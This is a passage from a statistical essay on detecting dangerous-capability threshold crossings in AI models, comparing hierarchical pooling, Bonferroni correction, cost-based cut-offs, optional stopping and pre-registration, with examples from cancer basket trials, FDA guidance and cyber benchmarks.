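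$$\hat\theta_k = c + \left(1 - \frac{(m-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_j (X_j - c)^2}\right)(X_k - c)$$

Here m is the number of quantities and c is any point chosen in advance. The expected total error is lower whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated, though the gain is tiny when the true values are far from c. Unlike Bayesian calibration, this guarantee doesn't depend on a prior, but it applies only to the total error.

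For a single ability, with a known centre and weight, the expected squared error after shrinkage is

$$w^2\sigma^2 + (1-w)^2(\theta_k - \mu)^2$$

The first term is the remaining sampling error, and the second is the bias from pulling the estimate towards the centre. The raw score has an expected squared error of σ². With a weight of 0.2 on the raw score, shrinkage reduces this error for any ability within about 1.2 standard errors of the centre and increases it for any ability further away.

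Suppose eight abilities are each half a standard error from the centre of −1, and hacking is at +1.5. Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error on each of the eight from 1 to 0.20 but raises it on hacking from 1 to 4.04, in units of the squared standard error. The total falls from 9 to 5.6. Shrinkage therefore suits an analyst who cares equally about all nine abilities, but not one who is looking for dangerous capabilities.

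Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a remedy in the early 1970s, which they called *limited translation*. The analyst shrinks the scores as usual but never moves an estimate more than D standard errors from its score. This limits the expected squared error on any single ability to 1 + D². When D is 1, the limit is 2, and the average error for abilities that come from the assumed distribution rises only from 0.20 to 0.29, so the cap keeps almost nine tenths of the gain from shrinkage.

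In a threshold check with a low centre, the cap lets a high enough score override the pooling. If the evaluator declares a crossing whenever the estimate is above the threshold, any score more than D standard errors above the threshold will qualify, however low the other scores are. With a cap of 1, the evaluator would detect the exceptional hacking ability 69% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 16% of the time for an ability exactly at its threshold. With D set to 2.54, the pooled rule would flag every score that Bonferroni's rule flags for nine checks.

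### Basket trials

Cancer researchers have tested hierarchical pooling on a similar problem. In a *basket trial*, patients whose tumours share a genetic alteration all receive the same drug, even though their tumours began in different organs. Each tumour type may have only 20 or 30 patients, so researchers are strongly tempted to use data from the other types when estimating its response rate. A tumour type corresponds to a benchmark, its patients to tasks, and the lowest worthwhile response rate to a capability threshold.

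Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*, simulated trials with four groups of patients. They compared a hierarchical design with separate trials that each had a 10% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate. If the drug worked in every group, the hierarchical design detected the effect in each at least 98% of the time. It also needed fewer patients when the drug didn't work. But if the drug worked in only one group, the chance of detecting the effect in that group fell to 65%. Berry and colleagues still considered the hierarchical design better in many scenarios, but warned that it could produce more false positives when only some groups respond.

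Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, report simulation results for those mixed cases, based on a planned trial in four types of cancer with up to 30 patients per type. A response rate of 20% counted as a failure and 35% as a success. They set each method's cut-off so that the false-positive rate was 10% when the drug worked for none of the types.

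| True response rates | Result reported | Separate analyses | Hierarchical model | Chu and Yuan's calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at 35% | Success detected, per type | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| One at 35%, three at 20% | Success detected in the one | 72% | 57% | 69% |
| One at 35%, three at 15% | Success detected in the one | 72% | 41% | 67% |
| One at 20%, three at 45% | False positive in the one | 10% | 55% | 12% |
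| One at 20%, three at 30% | False positive in the one | 10% | 52% | 20% |

The third row is the closest to a model with one exceptional ability, since the other three types are below the failure mark rather than at it. In that row, pooling reduces the chance of detection from 72% to 41%. The last two rows show the opposite error, where pooling makes a false detection more likely for the one type that doesn't respond because the other three do.

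Chu and Yuan blame the estimate of the spread, as Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn had in 2013. A trial with 10 or fewer tumour types has too little information to tell whether the types differ, no matter how many patients have each type. But part of the problem may be Chu and Yuan's prior for the spread, an inverse-gamma with very small parameters. Gelman had warned that such priors shrink too much. When Chu and Yuan tried a half-normal prior instead, the error fell only from 55% to 49%.

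Their own solution is to stop estimating the spread in the usual way. They calculate a chi-squared statistic T, which measures how much the response rates differ, and set the variance between types by a formula:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = e^{-5.98}\,T^{\,6.83}$$

Because T is raised to a high power, a modest increase in T nearly eliminates pooling. The variance is 1 when T is 2.4, which gives strong pooling, and about 80 when T is 4.6, which gives almost none. With four identical tumour types, T would exceed 4.6 by chance about a fifth of the time, so the method often pools very little when pooling would have helped. This is why it detects 81% of successes when all four types respond, compared with 97% for the ordinary hierarchical model.

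*Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) cites a real example of mixed results, the MyPathway study, in which the response to a two-drug combination differed greatly between tumour types with the same altered gene. Those tumours at least shared a biological reason to respond alike, and there is less reason to group hacking with virology.

### No extra power at a fixed error rate

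Better pooling methods can't avoid this problem if the evaluator insists on a strict limit on the error rate. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proved that borrowing from existing data cannot increase power while keeping the false-positive rate at its original limit, if a most powerful test exists without borrowing. Such tests exist for most simple comparisons, including a one-sided check against a threshold.

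Their example is a trial of 40 children, testing a drug that is uninteresting if only 20% respond. Analysed alone, the trial needs 13 responders for a positive result, and its false-positive rate is 4.3%. In an earlier trial of the same drug, 12 of 40 adults responded. If a hierarchical model adds the adult data, 12 responders among the children are enough. The chance of detecting a true response rate of 30% then rises from 42% to 56%, but the false-positive rate rises to 8.8%. Raising the required posterior probability from 0.95 to 0.97 restores the original error rate, but the trial then needs 13 responders again, so the adult data no longer make any difference.

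Once the outside data are known, any sensible pooling method amounts to applying a cut-off to the new data, and the ordinary test already uses the best cut-off for its error rate. The same applies to nine benchmarks with independent errors if the error limit must hold for every combination of true abilities. The other eight scores carry no information about the random error in the ninth. They can help only if the evaluator assumes that the abilities are related and accepts a higher error rate when they aren't.

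Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think researchers who want the benefits of borrowing outside information should give up strict control of the error rate and ask whether they trust that information.

The US drug regulator takes a similar position in draft guidance from January 2026, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). In conventional trials, companies almost always limit the family-wise error rate to 2.5%, one-sided, across the primary and secondary outcomes. The draft accepts that this limit may not suit a trial that borrows information, since borrowing typically raises the rate of false positives. A company can instead propose a rule of the form

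$$P(d > a) > c$$

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest worthwhile effect, and c is the required posterior probability. The company and the FDA may choose c by interpreting the probability directly or by weighing the consequences of each error. The draft even advises against using the rise in false positives to measure how much a prior matters. That calculation assumes the drug has no effect, which contradicts a prior that assumes it has one.

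In return, a company must explain in detail why the outside data are relevant and simulate what happens when those data conflict with the new results, including the case where the drug doesn't work in the new population. The final report should give results for several degrees of borrowing. The draft also separates the prior for the analysis from the priors for the simulations, because a simulation that draws its effects from the analyst's own prior will make that prior look good. An AI evaluator could similarly simulate models with one exceptional ability and check how often the planned analysis finds it.

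In one of the draft's examples, a drug targets a molecule that only some patients' tumours have. The company should expect the drug to work better in those patients, so it shouldn't treat the two groups as exchangeable. The same reasoning applies to a model that its developer trained heavily on hacking.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good recent candidate for a model with one exceptional capability. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the company considered its hacking skills so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's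 GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The index mostly measures how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So a group of only cyber benchmarks can still measure different abilities.

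No one has published a version of the 7-month estimate that pools it with other domains, and Epoch AI's analysis has no comparable figures for biology or AI research. The following calculation is therefore hypothetical. It assumes that the average lead across domains was zero for both models and uses zero as the centre for pooling. The published intervals imply standard errors of roughly 3 months for Mythos Preview and 1.2 months for GPT-5.5. The last column uses an arbitrary threshold of 5 months.

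| Assumed spread between domains | Mythos Preview's lead | GPT-5.5's lead | Probability that Mythos Preview leads by more than 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 7.0 months | 3.0 months | 0.75 |
| 5 months | 5.1 months | 2.8 months | 0.52 |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 2.6 months | 0.24 |
| 2 months | 2.2 months | 2.2 months | 0.04 |

Pooling would still have shown Mythos Preview ahead of the trend, but with a spread of 2 months, it would have looked no further ahead than GPT-5.5. Pooling moves its estimate more than GPT-5.5's because its original lead was larger and less certain. The model's strength may have caused the extra uncertainty. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum scores on Cybench and CyberGym, so fewer benchmarks could measure how far ahead it was. Pooling may often shrink estimates most for the models where accuracy matters most.

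The pooled estimate also depends on the assumed centre. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz did not consider the model a break in the trend after allowing for its greater size and the time since earlier models, and he thought its other abilities were probably less alarming. If the greater size had put the model about 5 months ahead on average across domains, pooling with a spread of 2 months would have given a cyber lead of 5.6 months, close to the original estimate. Whether a centre from other domains is useful evidence depends on which explanation of the correlations is right, the "deep" or the "contingent" one.

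Pooling can also wrongly combine results from different versions of a model. Some early comparisons used a checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, but the version that outside organisations received in April was much stronger. Epoch AI kept the two separate. Treating them as one model would have lowered the estimate for the stronger version even before any pooling across domains.

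### Repairs and their costs

An analyst can make pooling safer by using a *heavy-tailed* prior, such as a Cauchy distribution, instead of a normal one. With a normal prior, the further a score is from the centre, the more the estimate is pulled back towards it. If the score has a weight of 0.2, a score 10 standard errors above the centre moves back by 8. A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme abilities more probability, so the pull weakens for scores far from the centre. With a Cauchy prior of scale 0.5, the same score moves back by only about 0.2.

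Another option is a *mixture prior*, which can exempt a benchmark from pooling. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) uses one to estimate how well a drug works in a subgroup of patients. The prior combines an informative part, based on the other patients, with a weak part centred on no effect. The more the subgroup's results resemble those of the other patients, the more the estimate draws on the other patients' data.

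In the hacking example, suppose the ability has a probability q of opting out. If it stays in, it comes from the usual group, with a centre of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If it opts out, it comes from a distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3. After adding the sampling error, the scores have variances of 1.25 and 10, so the posterior odds of opting out are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{N(X;\,-1,\,10)}{N(X;\,-1,\,1.25)}$$

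where N(X; −1, v) is the normal density at X with mean −1 and variance v. With q at 10%, a score of 2 makes it about as likely as not that the benchmark has opted out. The probability of a crossing is then 0.56, compared with 0.19 under the ordinary normal prior.

The next table applies the more-likely-than-not rule with different priors.

| Prior for the ability | Score needed | Chance of detecting an ability of +1.5 | False alarms for an ability exactly at the threshold |
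|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.0 | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| Mixture, 1% chance of opting out | 2.7 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Mixture, 10% chance | 1.9 | 35% | 3% |
| Cauchy | 1.2 | 60% | 11% |
| Mixture, 50% chance | 1.0 | 70% | 16% |

Each prior sets a different cut-off for the same score, so a higher chance of detection always comes with more false alarms, as the result of Kopp-Schneider and colleagues implies. The evaluator sets the strictness of the check by choosing q. One model's scores aren't enough to determine whether exceptional abilities occur in 1% of cases or 10%. The Cauchy prior is also a strong assumption, because it gives the model a 15% chance of being above the threshold before any testing, compared with 2% for the normal prior.

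Opting out prevents fewer false alarms when the centre is high. In the earlier example with a centre of +1, a 10% chance of opting out reduces the false-alarm rate only from 63% to 44%. A score near the threshold is just one standard error from that centre, so it is weak evidence that the benchmark is an exception. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that robust priors are meant to limit extreme harm from conflicting data but still involve trade-offs.

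Pooling only within domains prevents poor virology scores from lowering the estimate for a hacking benchmark. The *Signature program*, a set of basket trials, similarly clustered cohorts of patients whose cancers had historically responded at similar rates before applying hierarchical models. Evaluators of AI models could choose the groups from past results or from what a developer says about training. They could instead keep one large group and add a predictor for specialised training. As Gelman and colleagues explain, the estimates then shrink towards the value the predictor implies rather than a common mean.

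But the choice of prior matters even more with smaller groups. Grouping by domain also doesn't protect an ability that is exceptional within its domain. If a model is unusually good at writing exploits but ordinary at finding flaws, pooling the two could still hide its skill at exploits.

The simplest safeguard is to publish the unpooled estimate next to the pooled one. An evaluator could add what Best and colleagues call a tipping-point analysis, which finds how much borrowing it takes to change the conclusion. For the first cyber benchmark in the invented example, with a score of 2.0 and a centre of −1.0, a crossing is more likely than not if the spread is above 0.71, and its probability exceeds 0.95 if the spread is above about 2.2. Both values are consistent with the nine scores, so readers could see that the data do not establish whether there was a crossing.

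Publishing both estimates takes almost no extra work, but a developer who wants to release the model can then rely on whichever is lower, unless a rule fixed before the test determines which one to use.

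## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A rule fixed before the test has to specify both whether to use the pooled or unpooled estimate and how probable it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before the developer acts. Whether a probability of 0.62 is high enough, for example, depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model without safeguards than to restrict a harmless one.

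### Weighing the two errors

Let p be the posterior probability of a crossing. Suppose a false alarm costs C_false and a miss costs C_miss, each compared with making the right decision. A developer who declares a crossing is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of declaring one is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of not declaring one is p × C_miss. Declaring a crossing is therefore cheaper when

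$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off for declaring the threshold crossed is a probability of 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.10. Requiring a probability of 0.95 makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss.

In the pooled analysis of the nine invented benchmarks, the probability that the threshold has been crossed is 0.62 for the first cyber benchmark and 0.11 for the second. A cut-off of 0.10 therefore flags both, even though the second benchmark's score is below its threshold. Bonferroni's rule flags neither. The next table uses the pooled probabilities to compare four possible decisions, with losses in units of one false alarm.

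| Decision | Expected false alarms | Expected misses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing (Bonferroni) | 0 | 0.99 | 8.9 |
| Flag the first cyber benchmark (uncorrected check) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Flag the first two cyber benchmarks (cost rule) | 1.26 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Flag all nine | 8.01 | 0 | 8.0 |

The cost rule necessarily has the lowest expected cost in the table, because the table assumes that the pooled probabilities are right. Nearly all of the reduction relative to Bonferroni comes from flagging the first benchmark.

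A low cut-off also makes pooling much less likely to hide an exceptional ability. In the earlier example, the model's hacking ability was 1.5 standard errors above the threshold, and the more-likely-than-not rule had a 0.6% chance of detecting it. Lowering the cut-off to 0.10 reduces the score needed from 4.0 to 1.1 and raises the chance of detection to 64%. At this cut-off, an ability exactly at its threshold sets off a false alarm 13% of the time.

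Without pooling, a cut-off of 0.10 would flag far too much. With a flat prior, it flags any score above −1.28, so it would falsely flag an ability one standard error below its threshold 61% of the time. With the pooled prior from the hacking example, it would do so 1.6% of the time.

In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue that every conclusion drawn from data depends on error costs, whether or not the analyst states them. They favour hierarchical models, but point out that these models don't supply the costs. More data can't supply them either. Two people can agree that the second cyber benchmark has a crossing probability of 0.11 and still disagree about whether to act.

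Greenland and Hofman therefore advise readers to ask who gains and who loses from a recommended method. In AI, the developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales and annoyed users, while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people. A developer that counted only its own losses would set the cut-off too high. One solution is for an outside evaluator to publish the probabilities and for someone else to decide in advance how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The exact ratio won't always matter. The first cyber benchmark should be flagged unless a false alarm is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a miss. The second should be flagged only if a miss is at least about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

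### Close calls

Luettgau and colleagues use an invented threshold of 25% correct answers to show why a score alone can't determine whether a model near the threshold is risky. Comparing each score with the threshold would label a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky, a distinction few people would accept. The researchers call for "probabilistic judgment and decision criteria" instead.

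If the benchmark has 1,000 tasks, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. With a flat prior, the two scores give crossing probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53, so the evidence is similar for both. Any decision rule still has a sharp boundary, and a probability cut-off of 0.10 puts it between scores of 23.2% and 23.3%. The advantage of this boundary is that acting and not acting have the same expected loss there, so a small change in the score has little effect on the expected loss of the decision.

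Luettgau and colleagues suggest checking whether an interval, such as a 95% one, overlaps the threshold. They don't base the cut-off on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. A developer who acted only when the whole 95% interval was above the threshold would need a crossing probability of about 0.975, which is sensible only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss.

The developer can also postpone the decision and run more tasks. Knowing an ability exactly would eliminate the expected loss from the best decision available now. That loss is equivalent to 0.38 false alarms for the first cyber benchmark and 0.88 for the second, because the second's probability is so close to the cut-off. Extra testing could therefore be more useful on the second benchmark, although the first looks more alarming.

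The cost rule treats all misses alike, but missing an ability far above a threshold is usually worse than missing one just above it. Suppose two benchmarks both have a crossing probability of 0.10, but one has a posterior twice as wide. If the ability it measures is above the threshold, the expected excess is also twice as large. If harm grows in proportion to that excess, the developer should be more cautious about the benchmark with the wider posterior.

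### Has the model crossed any threshold?

Some decisions, such as whether to delay a release, concern the whole model. The developer may then want the probability that it has crossed at least one threshold. If the centre and spread of the abilities are known, the nine posteriors are independent, and the probability is

$$1 - (1-0.62)(1-0.11)\cdots(1-0.01) \approx 0.74$$

Allowing for uncertainty about the centre lowers this slightly, to 0.72, because it makes the abilities positively correlated. Neither figure needs a multiplicity correction, since the calculation already includes all nine chances of a crossing.

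The seven benchmarks that the cost rule leaves unflagged have a combined probability of 0.23 of including at least one crossing, although none has a probability above 0.08 on its own. Whether this matters depends on how the costs combine. If each threshold has its own safeguard and the costs add up, deciding on each benchmark separately gives the lowest expected total cost, however many benchmarks there are. But if a single crossing is enough to justify a delay and further crossings would add little harm, the developer should compare the combined probability for all nine benchmarks with the cut-off. That probability is 0.74, so delay would be the better choice even if the two errors were equally costly.

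The combined probability is very sensitive to τ, the assumed spread between abilities. It falls to 0.25 if τ is 0.5 and rises to 0.86 if τ is 1. With flat priors it is almost useless, because the multiplicity problem returns and exaggerates the probability of danger. Nine scores that are each one standard error below their thresholds would give a 0.79 probability of at least one crossing, and adding more such benchmarks would push that probability towards 1.

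### The case for a family-wise guarantee

A 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm suits a field in which false alarms are worse than misses. With a flat prior, testing at the 5% level treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. Bonferroni's correction for nine tests raises that to 179 times. Greenland and Hofman think the correction is justified only if real effects are very rare and false alarms are far worse than misses for everyone affected.

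The rarity of crossings can be enough to justify a cut-off as strict as Bonferroni's. Under the prior in the hacking example, with a centre of −1 and a spread of 0.5, a score at Bonferroni's cut-off of 2.54 has only a 0.26 probability of being a crossing. That cut-off suits a developer who considers a miss about three times as bad as a false alarm. If the spread is 0.82, the probability is 0.75, and the same cut-off suits a developer who considers a false alarm about three times as bad as a miss.

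The best reason to keep the Bonferroni correction is that its guarantee doesn't depend on a prior. The correction needs valid p-values, but nobody has to estimate how much abilities differ or decide which benchmarks resemble each other. An outsider with the scores, standard errors and thresholds can check the result in a few minutes. The correction also gives a developer who wants a particular answer fewer choices to adjust than a hierarchical model does. Luettgau and colleagues accept that choosing priors gives researchers extra freedom, but argue that stating the priors openly lets others criticise the choice.

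Bonferroni's rule leaves one important choice open, the number of tests. If a developer added 91 benchmarks on which the model is nowhere near a threshold, the cut-off would rise from 2.54 to 3.29, and the chance of detecting an ability two standard errors above its threshold would fall from 30% to 10%.

Honest researchers also disagree about which tests to count, as in the dispute over the Swedish study of grandparents and grandchildren. Senn gives another example in a comment on *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations*, a blog post by Deborah Mayo. By convention, a laboratory corrects for multiple tests if it compares eight antifungal treatments with a control in a single experiment, but not if it runs a separate experiment for each treatment. Senn calls this "just mad", particularly as the separate experiments are more likely to produce at least one false positive.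 The number of tests is hard to manipulate only if somebody without a stake in the result sets the list of tests in advance.

A developer more worried about missing a crossed threshold can reverse the test and require evidence that each ability is *below* its threshold. The correction then limits the risk of wrongly clearing an ability. With nine benchmarks, the Bonferroni correction clears an ability only if its score is at least 2.54 standard errors below the threshold. None of the nine invented scores is that low, but three would be cleared without the correction.

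A developer who waives safeguards only when a model passes all nine benchmarks needs no multiplicity correction to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model at or below 5%. A dangerous model has crossed the threshold on at least one benchmark, and an uncorrected 5% check on that benchmark would miss this at most 5% of the time. However, this rule causes many false alarms. A model three standard errors below every threshold would pass all nine checks only 44% of the time.

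### Choices made after seeing the results

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) explain that an analyst who runs just one test can still have a multiplicity problem if different data would have led them to choose a different test. They imagine a researcher who expects the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a maths problem to depend on whether the problem is about health care or the military. The effect might appear only among men, only among women, or only in one context, and the researcher could explain any of these patterns afterwards. Because the choice of test depends on the data, the p-value is misleading even if the researcher never tries the other analyses.

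This warning seems to contradict Gelman and colleagues, who had written that the multiple comparisons problem "can disappear entirely" from a hierarchical perspective. Gelman's *In one of life's horrible ironies* remarks that he wrote a paper about why researchers usually don't have to worry about multiple comparisons and now spends lots of time worrying about them. The positions are compatible if the hierarchical model includes every relevant comparison and the analyst didn't adjust the model to suit the results. Gelman and Loken still favour analysing all the comparisons together, but warn that the results can be sensitive to assumptions when there are few comparisons.

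Mayo replied that the same flexibility would undermine a Bayesian analysis, and she could not see how the concern disappears "except by assuming some prior takes care of it". Her objection is strong for the nine invented benchmarks. The analyses below all use the same scores and a cut-off of 0.10.

| Analysis | First cyber benchmark | Second cyber benchmark | Number of benchmarks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
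| No pooling | 0.98 | 0.34 | 5 |
| One group, τ = 2 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Each domain pooled separately, τ = 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 3 |
| Domains nested in one model | 0.51 | 0.35 | 3 |
| One group, τ = 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 2 |
| One group, τ = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Complete pooling | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

An evaluator could defend most of these analyses. One evaluator might notice that the three cyber scores are fairly high and decide that each domain needs its own centre, which is sensible but suggested by the data. Another might keep a single group because hacking and biology scores have been correlated in the past. The two could flag different numbers of benchmarks even if each tried only one model.

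The first cyber benchmark is flagged in every row except complete pooling. With a single group, it stays above the cut-off as long as τ is at least 0.44. The second is flagged in five of the seven rows, so that conclusion is much less secure.

Evaluators can limit this problem by fixing the analysis before they see any scores. The plan would have to cover the benchmarks, thresholds, groups, priors, cost ratio, and rules for excluding broken tasks and failed runs. It should also list the alternative models for the sensitivity table, since an evaluator who chose them later could make a fragile conclusion look stable. In draft guidance, the FDA asks drug companies to plan sensitivity analyses with a range of reasonable priors.

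Gelman and Loken think advance registration is hardly possible for most of their own research, because they often analyse public data they already know and learn a lot by exploring it. They think registration is more useful where researchers can easily collect new data. AI evaluation is often closer to that case, though difficult tasks are expensive to write and run.

If an evaluator finds a good reason in the scores to change the statistical model, they can make the change and test it on fresh tasks. Gelman and Loken recommend exploring first and then replicating, and cite an experiment by Nosek, Spies and Motyl on political attitudes and perception. In the first study, the researchers found a large, statistically significant effect. They then collected a large new sample, which they estimated gave them more than a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but the replication's p-value was 0.59.

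### Testing again

Developers test new versions every few months. With nine checks on each of five releases, uncorrected tests at the 5% level have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm in the worst case. Even if the developer applies Bonferroni's rule separately to each release, the chance across all five releases is 22%. To limit it to 5% for the whole series, the developer would need a cut-off of 3.06 standard errors. Instead of raising the cut-off, the developer can include the earlier releases in a hierarchical model, if the model allows for the usual improvement between versions.

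Checking one model repeatedly as data accumulate causes a similar problem. *Frequentist implications of optional stopping on Bayesian hypothesis tests* (Sanborn and Hills) lists the chances of rejecting a true null hypothesis under repeated testing at the 5% level. The chance is 14% with five tests, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty, and it approaches certainty as the number increases. Ten independent tests would give 40%, more than the 19% for repeated tests, because each repeated test reuses the earlier data and the errors are therefore positively correlated. A developer who keeps adding tasks until the score looks reassuringly low can wrongly clear a model in the same way.

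Many Bayesians think this practice, called *optional stopping*, is harmless. Once the data are in, the posterior is the same whether the researcher planned the sample size or stopped because the result looked good. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended this view with simulations. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeated and extended those simulations in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*.

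In one of these simulations, half of the data sets come from a null hypothesis with a mean of zero, and the rest come from an alternative whose mean is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Sampling stops when the posterior odds reach 10 to 1 in either direction, or after 25 observations. The final odds remain accurate despite this optional stopping. Among data sets that end with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the alternative, for example, about ten times as many come from the alternative as from the null.

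De Heide and Grünwald accept this result, but point out that the simulated effects come from the analyst's own prior. They ran a similar test with a widely used default prior and gave the true effect a fixed, moderate size. The posterior odds were only slightly wrong with a fixed sample size, but much less accurate with optional stopping, and they tended to overstate the evidence when sampling stopped early. Optional stopping therefore makes it more important for the prior to be right.

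De Heide and Grünwald test whether someone really believes a prior by asking whether that person would bet on it. One popular prior for the bias of a coin makes extreme biases much more probable than near-fairness. They offered a bet that this prior implies is favourable to several Bayesians who use it for testing, and most refused. In the hacking example, the pooled prior gives odds of more than three million to one against an ability as high as +1.5. An evaluator who wouldn't bet at anything near those odds shouldn't rely on that prior to make optional stopping safe.

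Some default priors also change with the design of the study, so it is unclear which version to use if the researcher stops early. For example, if the prior on τ is set in units of standard errors, running four times as many tasks halves the standard error, and so halves the differences between true abilities that are plausible under the prior. Setting the prior in percentage points or log-odds avoids this.

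De Heide and Grünwald also describe tests that keep their error limit however often the researcher looks. Wald's sequential likelihood ratio test is one of them. For a threshold of 0.80, an evaluator could compare an ability of 0.80 with one of 0.90 like this:

1. Start with a total of 1.
2. After each success, multiply the total by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5.
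4. Declare a crossing if the total reaches 20.

If the true ability is 0.80, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. For any lower ability, it is less than 1. The total therefore does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the evaluator checks the total after every task, as long as the tasks are independent draws.

With nine such tests, the family-wise error rate stays within 5% if each total has to reach 180 instead of 20. A model with an ability of 0.90 would need about 80 tasks on average to reach 20, and about 140 to reach 180.

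### Simulating the whole procedure

An evaluator can simulate the complete procedure by assuming a set of true abilities, generating scores from them, applying every step of the plan and counting the errors. Simulation is useful here because no simple formula covers the combination of an estimated spread, a choice of groups, optional stopping and a cut-off based on the consequences of errors.

The FDA's draft describes two ways to judge such simulations. If a company uses Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive trial, rather than to borrow outside information, it may choose the posterior cut-off that keeps the family-wise error rate at the usual limit. If the company and the agency agree that the trial doesn't need that limit, the company can report how often its positive conclusions would be correct under a range of assumptions, including pessimistic ones.

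We can calculate the results exactly when the prior is fixed and there is no optional stopping. The pooled rule below uses the prior from the hacking example and a cut-off of 0.10.

| True abilities, in standard errors from the threshold | Result | Bonferroni | Uncorrected 5% checks | Pooled cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine at −1 | At least one false alarm | 0.2% | 4% | 14% |
| All nine at 0 | At least one false alarm | 4.9% | 37% | 71% |
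| Hacking at +1.5 | Hacking detected | 15% | 44% | 64% |
| Hacking at +1.5, with a scaffold that lowers its score by 1 | Hacking detected | 2% | 13% | 26% |

Because the prior is fixed, the pooled rule applies the same cut-off of 1.13 to every score, and its higher detection rate comes from accepting more false alarms. If the developer raised the required probability from 0.10 to about 0.26 to keep the family-wise rate within 5%, the pooled rule would become Bonferroni's rule, and the chance of detecting the hacking ability would fall back to 15%.
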